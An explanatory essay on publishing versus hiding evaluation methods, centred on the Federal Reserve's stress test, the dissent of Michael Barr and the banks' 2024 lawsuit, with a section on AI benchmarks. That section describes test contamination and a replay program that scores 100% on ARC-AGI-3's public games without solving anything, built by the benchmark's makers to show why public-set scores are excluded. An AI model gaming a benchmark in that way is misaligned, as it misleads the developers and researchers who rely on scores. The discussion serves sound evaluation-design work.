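# Publishing or Hiding Evaluation Methods to Prevent Gaming

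## What an evaluator can reveal or hide

Bank supervisors, school authorities and AI researchers all run evaluations, which are procedures for grading what a bank, a school or a computer system does. The evaluation method consists of the criteria, the scoring formula, the questions, and the conditions under which the graded party answers them. Evaluators have to decide how much of this to tell the parties they grade. The decision matters most when the grade has consequences, because a party that knows exactly how it is graded can focus on raising its grade and neglect what the grade is meant to measure. Hiding the method makes this kind of gaming harder, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that the method is mistaken or unfair.

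### Gaming and real improvement

Suppose an education ministry wants pupils to know 40 mathematics topics, and grades each school on an exam that covers 5 of them. At one school, pupils answer 60% of questions correctly on every topic. The school has 200 spare teaching hours, and each hour spent on a topic raises pupils' scores on that topic by one percentage point.

If the ministry keeps the 5 topics secret, the school has no reason to favour any of the 40, so it spends 5 hours on each. Both its exam score and its pupils' knowledge of the syllabus rise to 65%. If the ministry publishes the 5 topics, the school can spend 40 hours on each of them, and its exam score rises to 100%. Average knowledge of the syllabus is still only 65%, because 5 topics are at 100% and the other 35 have stayed at 60%.

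Gaming means raising the score without a matching gain in what the evaluator set out to measure, so 5 of the school's 40 extra points reflect real improvement and the other 35 are gaming. Nobody cheated, and the pupils learned as much in total as they would have under secrecy. But the ministry can no longer tell this school from one whose pupils have mastered all 40 topics.

The 35 spurious points exist only because the exam covers less than the ministry cares about. If the exam had covered all 40 topics, publishing the list would have done no harm, because the school could have raised its score only by teaching the syllabus. The danger of disclosure therefore depends on how much of the goal the score leaves out, and in practice most scores leave out a lot.

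### The parts of an evaluation

Treating the method as a single unit is too coarse for deciding what to publish. The table therefore splits the ministry's exam into its parts. It also includes the goal and the results, which aren't strictly part of the method but which an evaluator can also reveal or hide.

| Part | In the school example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pupils know the 40 topics |
| Criteria | What counts as knowing a topic, such as a correct result or a sound method |
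| Scoring rule | The formula that turns marked papers into the school's grade |
| Test items | This year's questions |
| Reference answers | The answer key |
| Conditions | Time allowed, permitted aids, supervision |
| Results | Scores by school, by topic or by pupil |

The ministry could publish the syllabus and the scoring rule but keep the questions secret until the morning of the exam. It could instead publish a long list of questions but not how much each one counts. It could also publish every school's total but withhold the marks for individual questions. These parts can't be fully separated, because some reveal others. For example, anyone who has the answer key can guess most of the questions.

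An evaluator can also choose when to reveal something and to whom. Questions that are secret in May can be public in July, and an inspector can see what the schools cannot. These are forms of partial disclosure, in which the evaluator reveals only some parts of the method, or reveals them only in some cases or after a delay. Almost every real evaluation is partially disclosed, so calling one "transparent" or "secret" is not very informative without specifying which part is meant.

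### How the Federal Reserve's stress test works

In the supervisory stress test, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates each year what large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Congress required the test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–09, to find out whether big banks hold enough capital (roughly, the shareholders' own money in the bank) to absorb heavy losses. The most important measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Those assets are the bank's loans and other holdings, with riskier ones counted more heavily.

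The calculation combines detailed data from banks on their loans, securities and trading positions with a scenario from the Federal Reserve, which is a hypothetical path for unemployment, prices and markets. In the severe scenario for 2026, unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points to 10% and real GDP fell by 4.6% from peak to trough (Federal Reserve, 2026). The exercise covered 32 banks.

The scoring rule is a set of statistical models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule that also explains the existing system, there are 21 of them, in four groups:

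- credit risk models project losses on loans;
- market risk models project losses on trading positions, securities and other assets held at market value;
- net revenue models project the bank's income and expenses;
- aggregation models combine these figures, allow for taxes and regulatory deductions, and arrive at a capital ratio.

Many of the models are regressions that apply relationships found in historical data to the scenario. They project nine quarters ahead and assume that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so that no bank can pass merely because it is projected to stop lending.

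Since 2020 the result has fed directly into a legal requirement. In that year the Federal Reserve (2020) replaced a fixed buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, the same for every large bank, with a stress capital buffer that varies with each bank's test result. A bank whose capital falls below the minimum plus the buffer faces limits on what it may pay out. The formula is short:

Stress capital buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

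If the sum comes to less than 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5% all the same.

An invented bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. Before taxes, the projected losses by the worst quarter of the scenario are $5 billion on loans and $1 billion on securities and trading, partly offset by $3 billion of net revenue. Capital falls to $9 billion and the ratio to 9%, a drop of 3 percentage points. The bank plans to pay $0.6 billion in dividends over the year, which adds 0.6 points, so its stress capital buffer is 3.6%. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2025) gives a 4.5% minimum for every large bank, which brings the total requirement to 8.1%, or $8.1 billion. The largest, globally important banks carry a further surcharge.

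The same bank could game the test. Suppose the models apply a 10% loss rate to one type of loan and 5% to another, but the bank's staff have good reason to think that both would lose 10% in a recession. The bank moves $20 billion from the first type to the second. Its projected losses fall by $1 billion, its buffer falls from 3.6% to 2.6%, and it can operate with $1 billion less capital, although its true exposure has not changed. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) uses "gaming" in this sense, to mean taking steps to pass the test without reducing risk. If the bank had moved into loans that really would lose only 5%, the same fall in the buffer would have been an improvement.

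A buffer of 2.6% is realistic. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2024) lists Ally Financial with that buffer and a total requirement of 7.1%, and American Express with the minimum buffer of 2.5% and a total requirement of 7.0%.

### What banks knew before 2025

To find a profitable swap, the hypothetical bank has to know the loss rates that the models assign to each type of loan. The Federal Reserve withheld those rates, though much of the rest of the method was public.

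The Federal Reserve gave banks the stress-test scenario, with a written description, by 15 February each year. It applied the scenario to their balance sheets as of the previous 31 December, so by then banks could no longer change which loans would be tested. They could still form a fair idea of the scenario before receiving it. A 2013 policy statement explained how staff build scenarios, starting with the path of unemployment, and the design requires unemployment to peak at 10% or higher, as Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, noted in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025).

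Results came out each June, bank by bank, with projected capital ratios, losses, revenues and expenses.

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of the models. From 2019 it added information on their structure and certain equations, a list of the key variables in each model, and worked illustrations on hypothetical loan portfolios. Barr points out that it also phased in material model changes over two years and explained them. Banks did not get the full equations with their coefficients, which determine how much a given change in unemployment or in a borrower's credit quality adds to projected losses. The Federal Reserve published those with its proposed rule in late 2025, after banking trade associations had sued over the test in December 2024. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its changes to the test's transparency on 30 September.

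### How an AI benchmark works

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of items, reference answers, a grader that compares a system's answers with the reference answers, and usually a leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Developers use the scores to advertise their models, and researchers and governments use them to judge how fast AI is improving.

ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has all of these in simple form. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The system must work out the rule and apply it to one or more new grids. Under the protocol described in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the system has two attempts at each new grid, and an answer counts only if the whole output grid is exactly right. The score is the share of grids solved in each task, averaged over all tasks,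 so a system that solves all the grids in one task, half the grids in a second and none in a third scores 50%.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, divides its tasks by who can see them. The benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, which anyone can download. Another 120 tasks are semi-private, and 120 are private. Private test sets exist mainly to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. A model trained on an item may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out.

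The semi-private set is not fully private because ARC Prize must send its items to outside companies to test leading commercial models, which run on those companies' computers. The foundation requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It reserves the private set for a competition in which entrants hand over their systems. The organizers run each system on fixed hardware with no internet connection, so the items never leave their control.

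An evaluator can publish its scoring method and prompt while keeping most test items closed, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the series. The system plays small, unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the aim. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the full scoring formula. For each level of a game, the grader divides a typical good human player's number of moves by the system's number and squares the result, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. If the human needs 10 moves and the system takes 100, the level scores (10/100)², or 1%. The foundation also publishes the exact prompt that every model receives. It has released 25 of the 135 games; 55 are semi-private and 55 are private.

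The foundation wrote a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. The program doesn't explore or infer anything, so its entire score comes from gaming. The foundation released it to show why it never reports public-set scores on its official leaderboard. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a catalogue page for the benchmark, scores for individual games are available only for the public set, while the hidden sets yield only totals. A developer learns much less about the hidden games from a total than they would from a list of passes and failures.

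Before 2025, the Federal Reserve announced its test items every February but withheld the exact scoring rule. ARC Prize does the opposite, publishing its scoring rule and withholding the test items. Withholding either one keeps the party being graded from calculating its score beforehand.

If both tests were fully public, anyone could confirm the answer to a puzzle, but outsiders could check a stress test's projected losses only by examining the models that produced them. The recession in a stress scenario never takes place, so there are no actual losses to compare with the projections.

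### Three positions on disclosure

Barr argues that full disclosure of the models and scenarios would amount to "handing out the questions to the test in advance" and would let banks lower their capital requirements without materially lowering their risks. The Federal Reserve argued in its 2025 proposal that publishing the models lets outsiders find faults in them, gives the public more confidence that the test is fair, and allows banks to plan. Leitner and Williams derive a case for partial disclosure from an economic model of a regulator and a bank, in which the regulator sometimes does best by revealing only part of what its own models imply, such as whether projected losses on an asset are above or below a threshold.

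## The case for secrecy: the Federal Reserve's dissenters

Michael Barr has made the fullest public case for keeping the stress test models secret, with little support. He was at the US Treasury during the government's first stress test in 2009 and became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2022. In October 2025, he was the only governor to vote against the plan to publish the models (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026).

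Barr accepts that banks should know a good deal about the test, but he wants them to remain uncertain about the rest because they won't know the terms of a real crisis beforehand. He thinks the test should measure resilience "under conditions not fully known in advance", so a bank that has prepared for one set of equations has shown only that it can cope with those.

Barr set out his objections in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025) in April and expanded them to ten points in October in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). Some concern what banks would do once they knew the models, and others what the Federal Reserve could no longer do once it had to seek public comment on every important change.

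### Loans that the models underprice

Barr expects banks that can read the Federal Reserve's models to shift towards assets for which the models project smaller losses than the banks themselves do. Riskier loans usually pay more interest, so a bank would earn the return on a risky loan while holding only the capital required for a safer one.

This can happen even if the models are right on average. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, spread evenly over ten types, and every type would lose 6% in a recession. The model projects 4% on five types and 8% on the other five, so the errors cancel out and the projected loss of $6 billion is correct. Once the bank knows the model's loss rates, it moves all its lending into the five types with the 4% rate. Its projected loss falls to $4 billion, but the loss it would actually suffer stays at $6 billion, so it can operate with $2 billion less capital.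 The errors no longer cancel out because the bank now holds only loans whose losses the model underestimates. Real banks couldn't move all their lending so easily, since they have customers and specialist staff to keep.

The Board majority replies that public scrutiny will remove such errors. Stephen Miran, a governor who voted for the proposal, argued that the stress test had never faced the rigorous testing that disclosure would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Fewer errors would give banks less to exploit, so the outcome depends on whether the Federal Reserve can correct errors faster than banks can exploit them. Barr points out that the Board acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase, but did not try to estimate how much this would reduce banks' capital.

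### Window dressing and the macro hedges

The test uses a bank's balance sheet on a single date, so a bank can window dress, or briefly adjust its balance sheet to look safer than it normally is. It might sell a risky portfolio in late December and buy a similar one in January. If the sale lowers its test result, the bank benefits from a lower buffer long after the risk has returned.

The old calendar made it harder for banks to adjust their balance sheets to the scenario, because they received it about six weeks after the measurement date. For the 2026 test, the Board published its proposed scenarios in October 2025, more than two months before the usual measurement date. Governor Lisa Cook acknowledged that early publication could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. She added that the risk was smaller in this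 cycle because the Board had frozen banks' buffers, so the 2026 results would not change them. That reason applies only to the 2026 test. The final rules also adjust the calendar, according to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, so future scenarios may not come out before the measurement date.

Barr supports his warning about gaming with one past episode. In the late 2010s, some banks began to buy "macro hedges", contracts that pay out if the whole economy or market does badly. Many of these hedges covered a deep recession much like the one in a stress scenario. Barr does not describe the contracts in detail, but such a hedge could work like a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a given date.

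Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a bank buys three-month options to sell the index at 70. These options are far "out of the money" because they are worth using only if the index falls below 70. Investors think a crash that large within three months is extremely unlikely, so they sell the options for 10 cents each.

The bank buys 50 million of these options for $5 million. In the stress scenario the index falls to 50, so each option pays $20 and the bank makes $1 billion. If the Federal Reserve counts the whole gain, the gain offsets $1 billion of projected losses on the bank's loans and trading positions. For a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that lowers the stress capital buffer by one percentage point, or $1 billion, unless the buffer reaches its 2.5% floor first. Barr said the actual hedges reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks.

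In a real recession, prices may take a year or more to reach their lowest point. Suppose the index drops to 85 in the first three months. The options expire without paying anything, and the bank has to buy new ones. Sellers now think the index could fall to 60, so they charge $2 per option, and the same protection costs $100 million for the next three months. If the index then falls to 75, the price might rise to $5 per option and the total cost to $250 million. The bank would be paying this just as its loan losses were mounting. Barr called the cost of maintaining such hedges in a downturn prohibitive, so he did not regard them as credible protection. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

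Barr names no banks and gives no total, and the episode predates his time on the Board. Even if his account is accurate, the Federal Reserve was still keeping most details of its models secret, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a regulator publishes them. To profit from a crash option, a bank needed to know only that the scenario would include a crash and that the Federal Reserve would count the gain. It could guess that there would be a crash from any earlier scenario.

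The macro hedges show that banks will pay to improve their results without becoming safer, and that a secret scoring rule doesn't stop them. Barr concludes that full disclosure would let them do more of this, which is plausible because a bank with the equations could work out which hedge saves the most capital per dollar spent. But the episode doesn't show how much more gaming to expect.

It better supports another of Barr's complaints, that the Board's new limits on how staff may design the scenarios will make the test easier to game and less able to probe unusual risks. But one change in the final rules works in the other direction. According to TNOnline, the Board will apply two different market shocks each year to banks with large trading operations and use whichever causes a bank the larger loss. A bank that has hedged against only one of the shocks may gain little.

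### One model for every bank

Each large bank also runs its own projections with its own models. This costs money, but it gives supervisors a second opinion, and a bank's analysts may notice a danger that the Federal Reserve's staff have missed. Barr fears that banks would invest less in this work if they could run the official models instead. That would create what he calls a "model monoculture", in which all banks measure risk the same way and miss the same dangers.

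This incentive could also push banks into the same assets. If the published models are too lenient on one type of commercial property loan, every large bank can see this and has a reason to lend more against such property. While the models are secret, banks will make different guesses about where they are lenient, so their mistakes will be more varied. A bank that loses money on an asset few others hold may be able to sell it to a healthier competitor, but if 32 banks hold the same failing asset, few competitors are left to buy it. Barr notes that the stress test leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks came under stress at once, so the results would not show this added danger.

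This argument is in some tension with Barr's defence of the old system. He says banks were "far from uninformed" because the Federal Reserve already gave them substantial information about the models every year. They also had large sums at stake, and any bank whose capital requirement depends on the official models has a reason to imitate them, even if it has to guess at the details. Full publication would make the imitation easier and more exact, but it would not create the incentive.

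Barr also expects banks to cut their management buffers, the capital they choose to hold above the requirement. Suppose a bank's requirement next year could be between 7% and 9%. A cautious bank will hold at least 9%. If it can calculate that the requirement will be 8%, it can safely pay out almost a percentage point of capital to its shareholders. There is some evidence that uncertainty makes banks more cautious. Barr recounts that, before 2020, large banks complained that the unpredictable test led them to commit to smaller payouts and hold more capital.

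The Board majority considers that unpredictability a defect. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, criticized the test for "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" in remarks quoted by the ABA Banking Journal. The Federal Reserve expects the final rules to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, according to TNOnline. On this point, the two sides disagree less about what banks will do than about whether it is desirable. The majority wants banks to be able to plan, which would reduce their need for spare capital.

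### Models that age and comments that push one way

The new rules require the Federal Reserve to seek public comment on every material change to its models. Banks keep inventing products and taking on new kinds of risk, and Barr fears that staff will be slower to update the models in response, or will stop trying, when each revision means drafting a proposal, waiting for comments and answering them. The models would then "ossify". In his April statement he cites the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies, whose regulator never updated its models after the comment process. He also doubts that the Federal Reserve has enough staff for the annual cycle of publication, comment and response.

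In February 2026, the Board decided to leave buffers unchanged until 2027 instead of updating them from the 2026 test. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), Barr called the frozen levels outdated and the decision an instance of the stagnation he had predicted. Bowman answered that waiting would let the Board use public feedback to correct deficiencies in the models before relying on them again (Federal Reserve, 2026).

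The freeze is weak evidence of permanent stagnation because it covers the transition from one system to another. It also did not obviously leave banks with too little capital. In the test results the Federal Reserve (2026) released in June, the aggregate capital of the 32 banks fell by 1.6 percentage points, less than the year before, so new buffers based on those results might well have been lower overall. But individual banks may have become riskier or safer since the previous test, and the frozen buffers do not reflect that.

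It is hard to predict how often the models will need revision. Staff can still make minor changes without asking for comment. Bowman (2026) told the Senate that one benefit of the proposal was public input on significant changes before they take effect, but Barr objects to the delay this would cause.

Barr also worries that most comments will come from banks. A bank has good reason to object when a model overstates its losses, but none when the model understates them. If the Federal Reserve accepts the valid objections, capital requirements will fall with each round of comments, which Barr calls a "one-way ratchet".

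The ten types of loan from the earlier example show how this could happen even if the regulator acts in good faith. The model projects losses of 8% on five types and 4% on the others, when the truth is 6% for all of them. Banks present good evidence that 8% is too high, and the Federal Reserve corrects it to 6%, but nobody mentions that 4% is too low. The model is now more accurate, since half of its errors are gone. But for a bank that holds all ten types equally, the projected loss has fallen from 6%, which was correct, to 5%.

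In the October 2025 press release (Federal Reserve, 2025), Bowman argued that the Board should not shield capital requirements from "meaningful public scrutiny". Academics, investors and campaigners can comment too, and some may want higher requirements, but it is unclear whether they will do the work. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports that the Board received only five comments, which it describes as representing a range of views. The final scenarios were substantially similar to the proposed ones, apart from two revisions to the market shock. One round with five comments is too little evidence to show whether a ratchet exists, and comments on scenarios may be a poor guide to comments on models, where banks have more to gain from technical detail.

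### Publication that nobody can undo

A regulator that keeps its models secret can publish them later if secrecy turns out to be a mistake. But if the comments showed that disclosure did more harm than good, Barr writes, there would be no way to "un-disclose" the models until they had changed materially.

Barr therefore objects that the Board released the models in October 2025 at the same time as it asked the public whether disclosure was a good idea. By then a negative answer would have been of little use. He would have asked for comments on disclosure and its alternatives before releasing the models.

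Bowman also criticized the timing, but she thought the Board had waited too long. In her statement that day (Federal Reserve, 2025), she regretted that it had acted only after a lawsuit became inevitable. The Board had promised in December 2024 to disclose the models, and a preliminary round of comments would have delayed disclosure further. That explains the Board's hurry, but it doesn't address Barr's point about what the Board gave up.

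Disclosure becomes less useful to banks as the Federal Reserve revises its models, because the old equations no longer predict the result. The damage lasts only if the models stay roughly the same, so Barr's objection is stronger if he is also right that the comment process will slow revisions.

### What the $115 billion measures

The Board proposed both to publish its models and to change several of them in the same package. The largest figures in Barr's October statement concern the changes. He writes that banks' projected capital ratios would have been roughly one percentage point higher, or about $115 billion of capital, if the new models for credit, market and operational risk had been used in the 2024 or 2025 tests.

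He gives several reasons for the difference. The new mortgage model, for example, leaves out regional variation in losses, and projected operational losses, such as those from fraud and lawsuits, no longer rise when the economy worsens. The $115 billion is extra capital that the banks would appear to have left in the hypothetical recession. The capital they must hold wouldn't necessarily fall by the same amount, since a bank already at the 2.5% floor would see no reduction in its buffer.

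The Board argued that a new model of banks' revenues would largely offset the effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and he expects banks to make those estimates more optimistic once they affect the result. If so, banks could game the new model even if its equations were secret.

The $115 billion is an estimate of how lenient three of the new models are, not of what banks would do if they knew the models. The difference would have been the same if the Board had adopted all of the new models without publishing them, and there would have been none if it had published the old ones unchanged.

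The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025) explains that on 1 December 2025 the Board released the 2025 results under both the old and the proposed models. The banks had fixed their balance sheets for that test before they saw the equations, so the comparison isolates the model changes well but provides no evidence about gaming. Barr does not estimate the effect of gaming in his statements either.

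The same distinction applies to some of Barr's later criticisms. In February 2026 he dissented from the release of the final scenarios because the Board had made other model changes that reduced the severity of the test. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr, 2026), a June speech, he said that all of the recent capital proposals together would lower requirements for the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion. The Federal Reserve maintained in September that the stress test rules would not materially affect total capital requirements, TNOnline reported. In his dissent that day, Barr repeated that the rules would significantly weaken both the test and the banks.

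### Separating the test from capital requirements

Barr proposes lowering the stakes of the test instead. The Federal Reserve would still run it and publish each bank's results, but would no longer use them to set the stress capital buffer. Barr argues that this would remove the legal grounds for putting the models and scenarios out for comment, so the Board could keep them secret and revise them quickly. It could also run several scenarios a year without having to decide which one should set a bank's requirement.

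Banks would have less reason to game such a test, because a better score would no longer automatically lead to a lower requirement. They would still have some reason, since investors would see the results and supervisors would act on them.

A fixed rule would set the buffer instead. Barr thinks the present minimum of 2.5% is probably about right for most large banks that are not globally important. Globally important banks with big trading operations have routinely needed more in past tests, and he would cover most of the difference with a requirement linked to the risk of their trading positions. If later tests showed that the rule regularly set the buffer too low or too high, the Board would revise it through notice and comment.

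Barr concedes that a fixed buffer would make requirements less tailored to each bank. For example, suppose two banks that are not globally important each have $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Under the present system, the first has a buffer of 2.6% and the second has a buffer of 4.5% because it makes riskier loans. If both buffers move to 2.5%, the first bank can operate with $0.1 billion less capital and the second with $2 billion less. A bank with a fixed buffer could also replace safer loans with riskier ones without changing its requirement, provided both carried the same risk weight. Banks know the risk weights, so some of the gaming that Barr wants to prevent could move from the stress test to the ordinary capital rules.

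To restore some of the tailoring, he would let the Board impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, as regulators in the United Kingdom can. He supported one such adjustment in *Statement on Morgan Stanley's Modified Capital Requirement* (Barr, 2025) and said he looked forward to the Board using the same power when requirements were too low. These decisions would rest partly on supervisors' judgement. The Federal Reserve used to judge banks' capital planning in a similar way and could block their payouts based on its assessments. It gave up that power in 2020 after banks objected that the assessments were subjective.

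## The case for disclosure: the banks' lawsuit and the 2026 rule

The 2020 rule reduced the Federal Reserve's discretion over payouts, but the banks had a new complaint because a secret formula now set their capital requirements. On 24 December 2024, five business groups sued the Federal Reserve Board in federal court in Ohio, in *Bank Policy Institute v. Board of Governors*. The Bank Policy Institute is a research and lobbying group whose members include JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. The other plaintiffs were the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Bankers League.

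The Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024) asked the court to declare that the Board should have put its models and scenarios out for notice and comment. It also asked for an order forbidding the Board to use any that had skipped this step to set capital requirements from 2026 onward. The groups said they supported both the stress test and the buffer. They did not ask the court to end the test, or to change the buffers that had taken effect in October 2024 or the test due in 2025.

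But they also asked the court to strike down, starting in 2026, the 2020 rule that created the stress capital buffer. Three months later, in the Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025), a request for a ruling without a trial, they also asked the court to set aside the results of the 2024 test.

The day before the groups sued, the Board announced that it would open its models to comment, citing "the evolving legal landscape", the ABA Banking Journal reported. The groups welcomed the announcement but still sued, because their right to challenge some of the Board's earlier decisions would expire in February 2025 and they could not be sure that the promised reform would arrive in time.

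### The legal claims

The Administrative Procedure Act requires a US agency to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones before it makes a "legislative rule", which is a binding rule that creates new obligations or changes someone's legal position. In the first two of the lawsuit's seven counts, the plaintiffs claim that the yearly scenarios and the models are legislative rules.

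The plaintiffs argue that the scenarios and models now have the force of law because, since 2020, they have determined each bank's capital buffer. Before then, every large bank had the same fixed buffer and the Board reviewed payouts case by case, so it could more easily have called the models an aid to its judgement. After 2020, a change to one coefficient could raise a bank's legal requirement without anyone making a separate decision about that bank.

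The plaintiffs relied on *McLouth Steel v. Thomas*, a 1988 case in which a federal appeals court held that an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) model was a legislative rule. They argued that their case was stronger because the EPA's model had not directly imposed obligations on anyone. Barr's plan to stop using the test to set buffers supports the view that direct obligations matter legally, since he expects the change to remove the legal grounds for seeking comment.

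The plaintiffs also used the Board's promise of reform against it. The Bank Policy Institute's motion cited a 2018 case in which the appeals court that covers Ohio gave weight to an agency's own recognition that a policy should go through notice and comment.

The third count is based on the Act's requirement that agencies publish rules that apply generally. Under the Act, an unpublished rule may not harm a party that lacked "actual and timely notice" of it. The fourth count is a similar argument based on the Due Process Clause, which requires fair notice before the government deprives anyone of property. The plaintiffs argue that a capital requirement deprives a bank of property by restricting what it may do with its own money.

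One possible reply to the constitutional claim is that banks do receive notice of the requirement, since the Board tells each bank its buffer by the end of June and the buffer takes effect on 1 October. But a bank cannot calculate how a business decision today will change next year's buffer. The plaintiffs would have had to persuade the court that fair notice requires disclosing the formula as well as the buffer.

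The last three counts challenge the Board's reasoning in its 2019 policy statements and its 2020 rule. An agency has to give a reasoned response to important objections, and the plaintiffs say the Board merely acknowledged them. In the 2020 rulemaking, when banks asked for the models to be open to comment, the Board answered that its testing methodology was not part of the proposal.

These claims would not all require the same disclosure. The Board could satisfy the fair-notice claim by giving finished models only to the banks. Notice and comment requires the Board to publish a proposed model and respond to criticism before using it. This process gives outsiders a better chance to find errors, but it also causes the delays that worry Barr.

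### The Board's refusal in 2019

The Board had already considered full disclosure in December 2017, when it acknowledged that publishing the models would raise confidence in the test, help banks foresee how changes in their business would affect their capital, and let academics suggest improvements. But it proposed to release only a fuller description of the models, estimated loss rates for some loans, and the hypothetical loan portfolios discussed above. It adopted that compromise in *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019).

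The Board's reasons closely resembled the ones Barr gives now. In passages the Bank Policy Institute quotes, the Board feared that banks would improve their results without reducing their risks, hold more of the same assets, and copy its models instead of building their own. Barr's phrase "model monoculture" appears in the 2017 notice. So the Board majority of 2025 reversed an earlier Board position.

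The Clearing House, a bank trade group that later became part of the Bank Policy Institute, had answered these points in January 2018. It objected to the word "gaming", arguing that a bank that adjusts to a regulation is showing "obedience and compliance". This is a good answer for a rule that directly prescribes the conduct the regulator wants, such as a speed limit. But the stress test is a measurement, and the Federal Reserve does not want low projected losses for their own sake. A bank that moves into loans whose losses the model underestimates complies with the rule but makes the measurement less accurate.

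The Clearing House also argued that banks could not sell large loan portfolios before the test and buy them back afterwards, because such loans are hard to sell, and that supervisors would notice if they tried. The argument is plausible for mortgages and business loans but weaker for securities and derivatives, which banks can trade quickly. Supervisors also took time to deal with the macro hedges.

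Its most important reply, which the Board majority later made too, was that any opportunity for gaming reveals a fault in the model, and that the Board should fix the fault with the public's help. It argued similarly that if the models are accurate, banks that crowd into the same assets will move towards safer ones. Both replies depend on the Board being able to correct errors faster than banks can exploit them.

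The Clearing House responded to the fear that banks would copy the official models by saying that other regulations already require banks to develop their own. Those regulations would ensure that banks still had their own models, but not that they kept investing in them.

### Swings, cushions and errors

The plaintiffs' main practical complaint is that buffers change sharply from year to year for reasons banks can't see. Economists at the Bank Policy Institute estimated that changes to the scenarios and models in 2022 raised the aggregate buffer by 0.4 percentage points, and by 0.6 points for globally important banks, although the banks' portfolios had not become riskier. Another trade association put the added requirement for three of the largest banks at $55 billion. In 2024, buffers rose by 0.7 points or more at nearly a third of banks, and by over two points at three of them.

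A buffer can change because the bank has changed its business or because the Board has chosen a different scenario or revised its models. Publishing the models would help a bank tell these causes apart, but it would not remove them. In one of the plaintiffs' examples, the severe scenario for 2018 held the yield on ten-year US government bonds steady, while the one for 2019 had it falling by about 2.2 percentage points. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the same bonds would have made large gains in the 2019 test but not in the 2018 test. The Board had published both scenarios, so secrecy did not cause this difference.

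The plaintiffs also cite a 2019 study by Bank Policy Institute economists, who compared the Board's projections with the banks' own under the same scenarios. The year-to-year changes in capital requirements implied by the two sets of projections had a correlation of only 25%, and those implied by the Board's models were about twice as volatile. The economists took this as a sign of flaws in the Board's models, but the banks' models may instead have been too slow to register changes in risk. The study is better evidence for a separate complaint, that banks could not predict their requirements.

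The plaintiffs argue that the management buffers banks hold against this uncertainty could support lending instead. This capital still benefits the public, since it would absorb losses in a crisis. But its size depends partly on how nervous a bank's managers are about the next test, so a safe bank may hold more of it than a risky one whose managers are more confident.

The plaintiffs' strongest example of an error outsiders could not find concerns operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, cyberattacks and legal violations. These losses made up 22% of all projected losses in the 2024 test and about 25% in 2023. The Board published only the total for all banks and, according to the plaintiffs, did not tell even the banks their own figures. If the model had badly overstated or understated one bank's operational-risk losses, neither the bank nor anyone else outside the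 Federal Reserve could have detected the mistake.

This also makes results hard to appeal. Since 2020, a bank has been able to ask the Board to reconsider its result, but the plaintiffs argue that a bank cannot effectively challenge a calculation it has never seen. They also say that appeals rarely succeed, citing a magazine article but giving no count. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Bowman, too, named the lack of an appeals process as one of the test's persistent problems. The Board does sometimes change a bank's figure, as it did with Morgan Stanley's requirement in 2025.

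The plaintiffs cite a separate set of capital rules to show what public comment can achieve. The Board and two other regulators proposed those rules in 2023 and published their formulas. One law firm counted 356 comments and found that more than 97% opposed the proposal or raised substantial concerns. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, told Congress that he expected "broad and material changes".

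The episode shows that people will study a published formula and that regulators may respond, but it doesn't show that the critics were right. The critics included civil rights advocates and academics as well as banks, but the pressure came overwhelmingly from one direction, which is also what we would see if Barr's "one-way ratchet" were at work.

### What survives the banks' self-interest

The plaintiffs' members gain from lower capital requirements. A bank with a smaller buffer can pay more to its shareholders or make more loans with the same capital. This is a reason to be careful with the industry's own estimates, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. Another useful test of each argument is whether it would still hold if the secret models were too lenient on banks.

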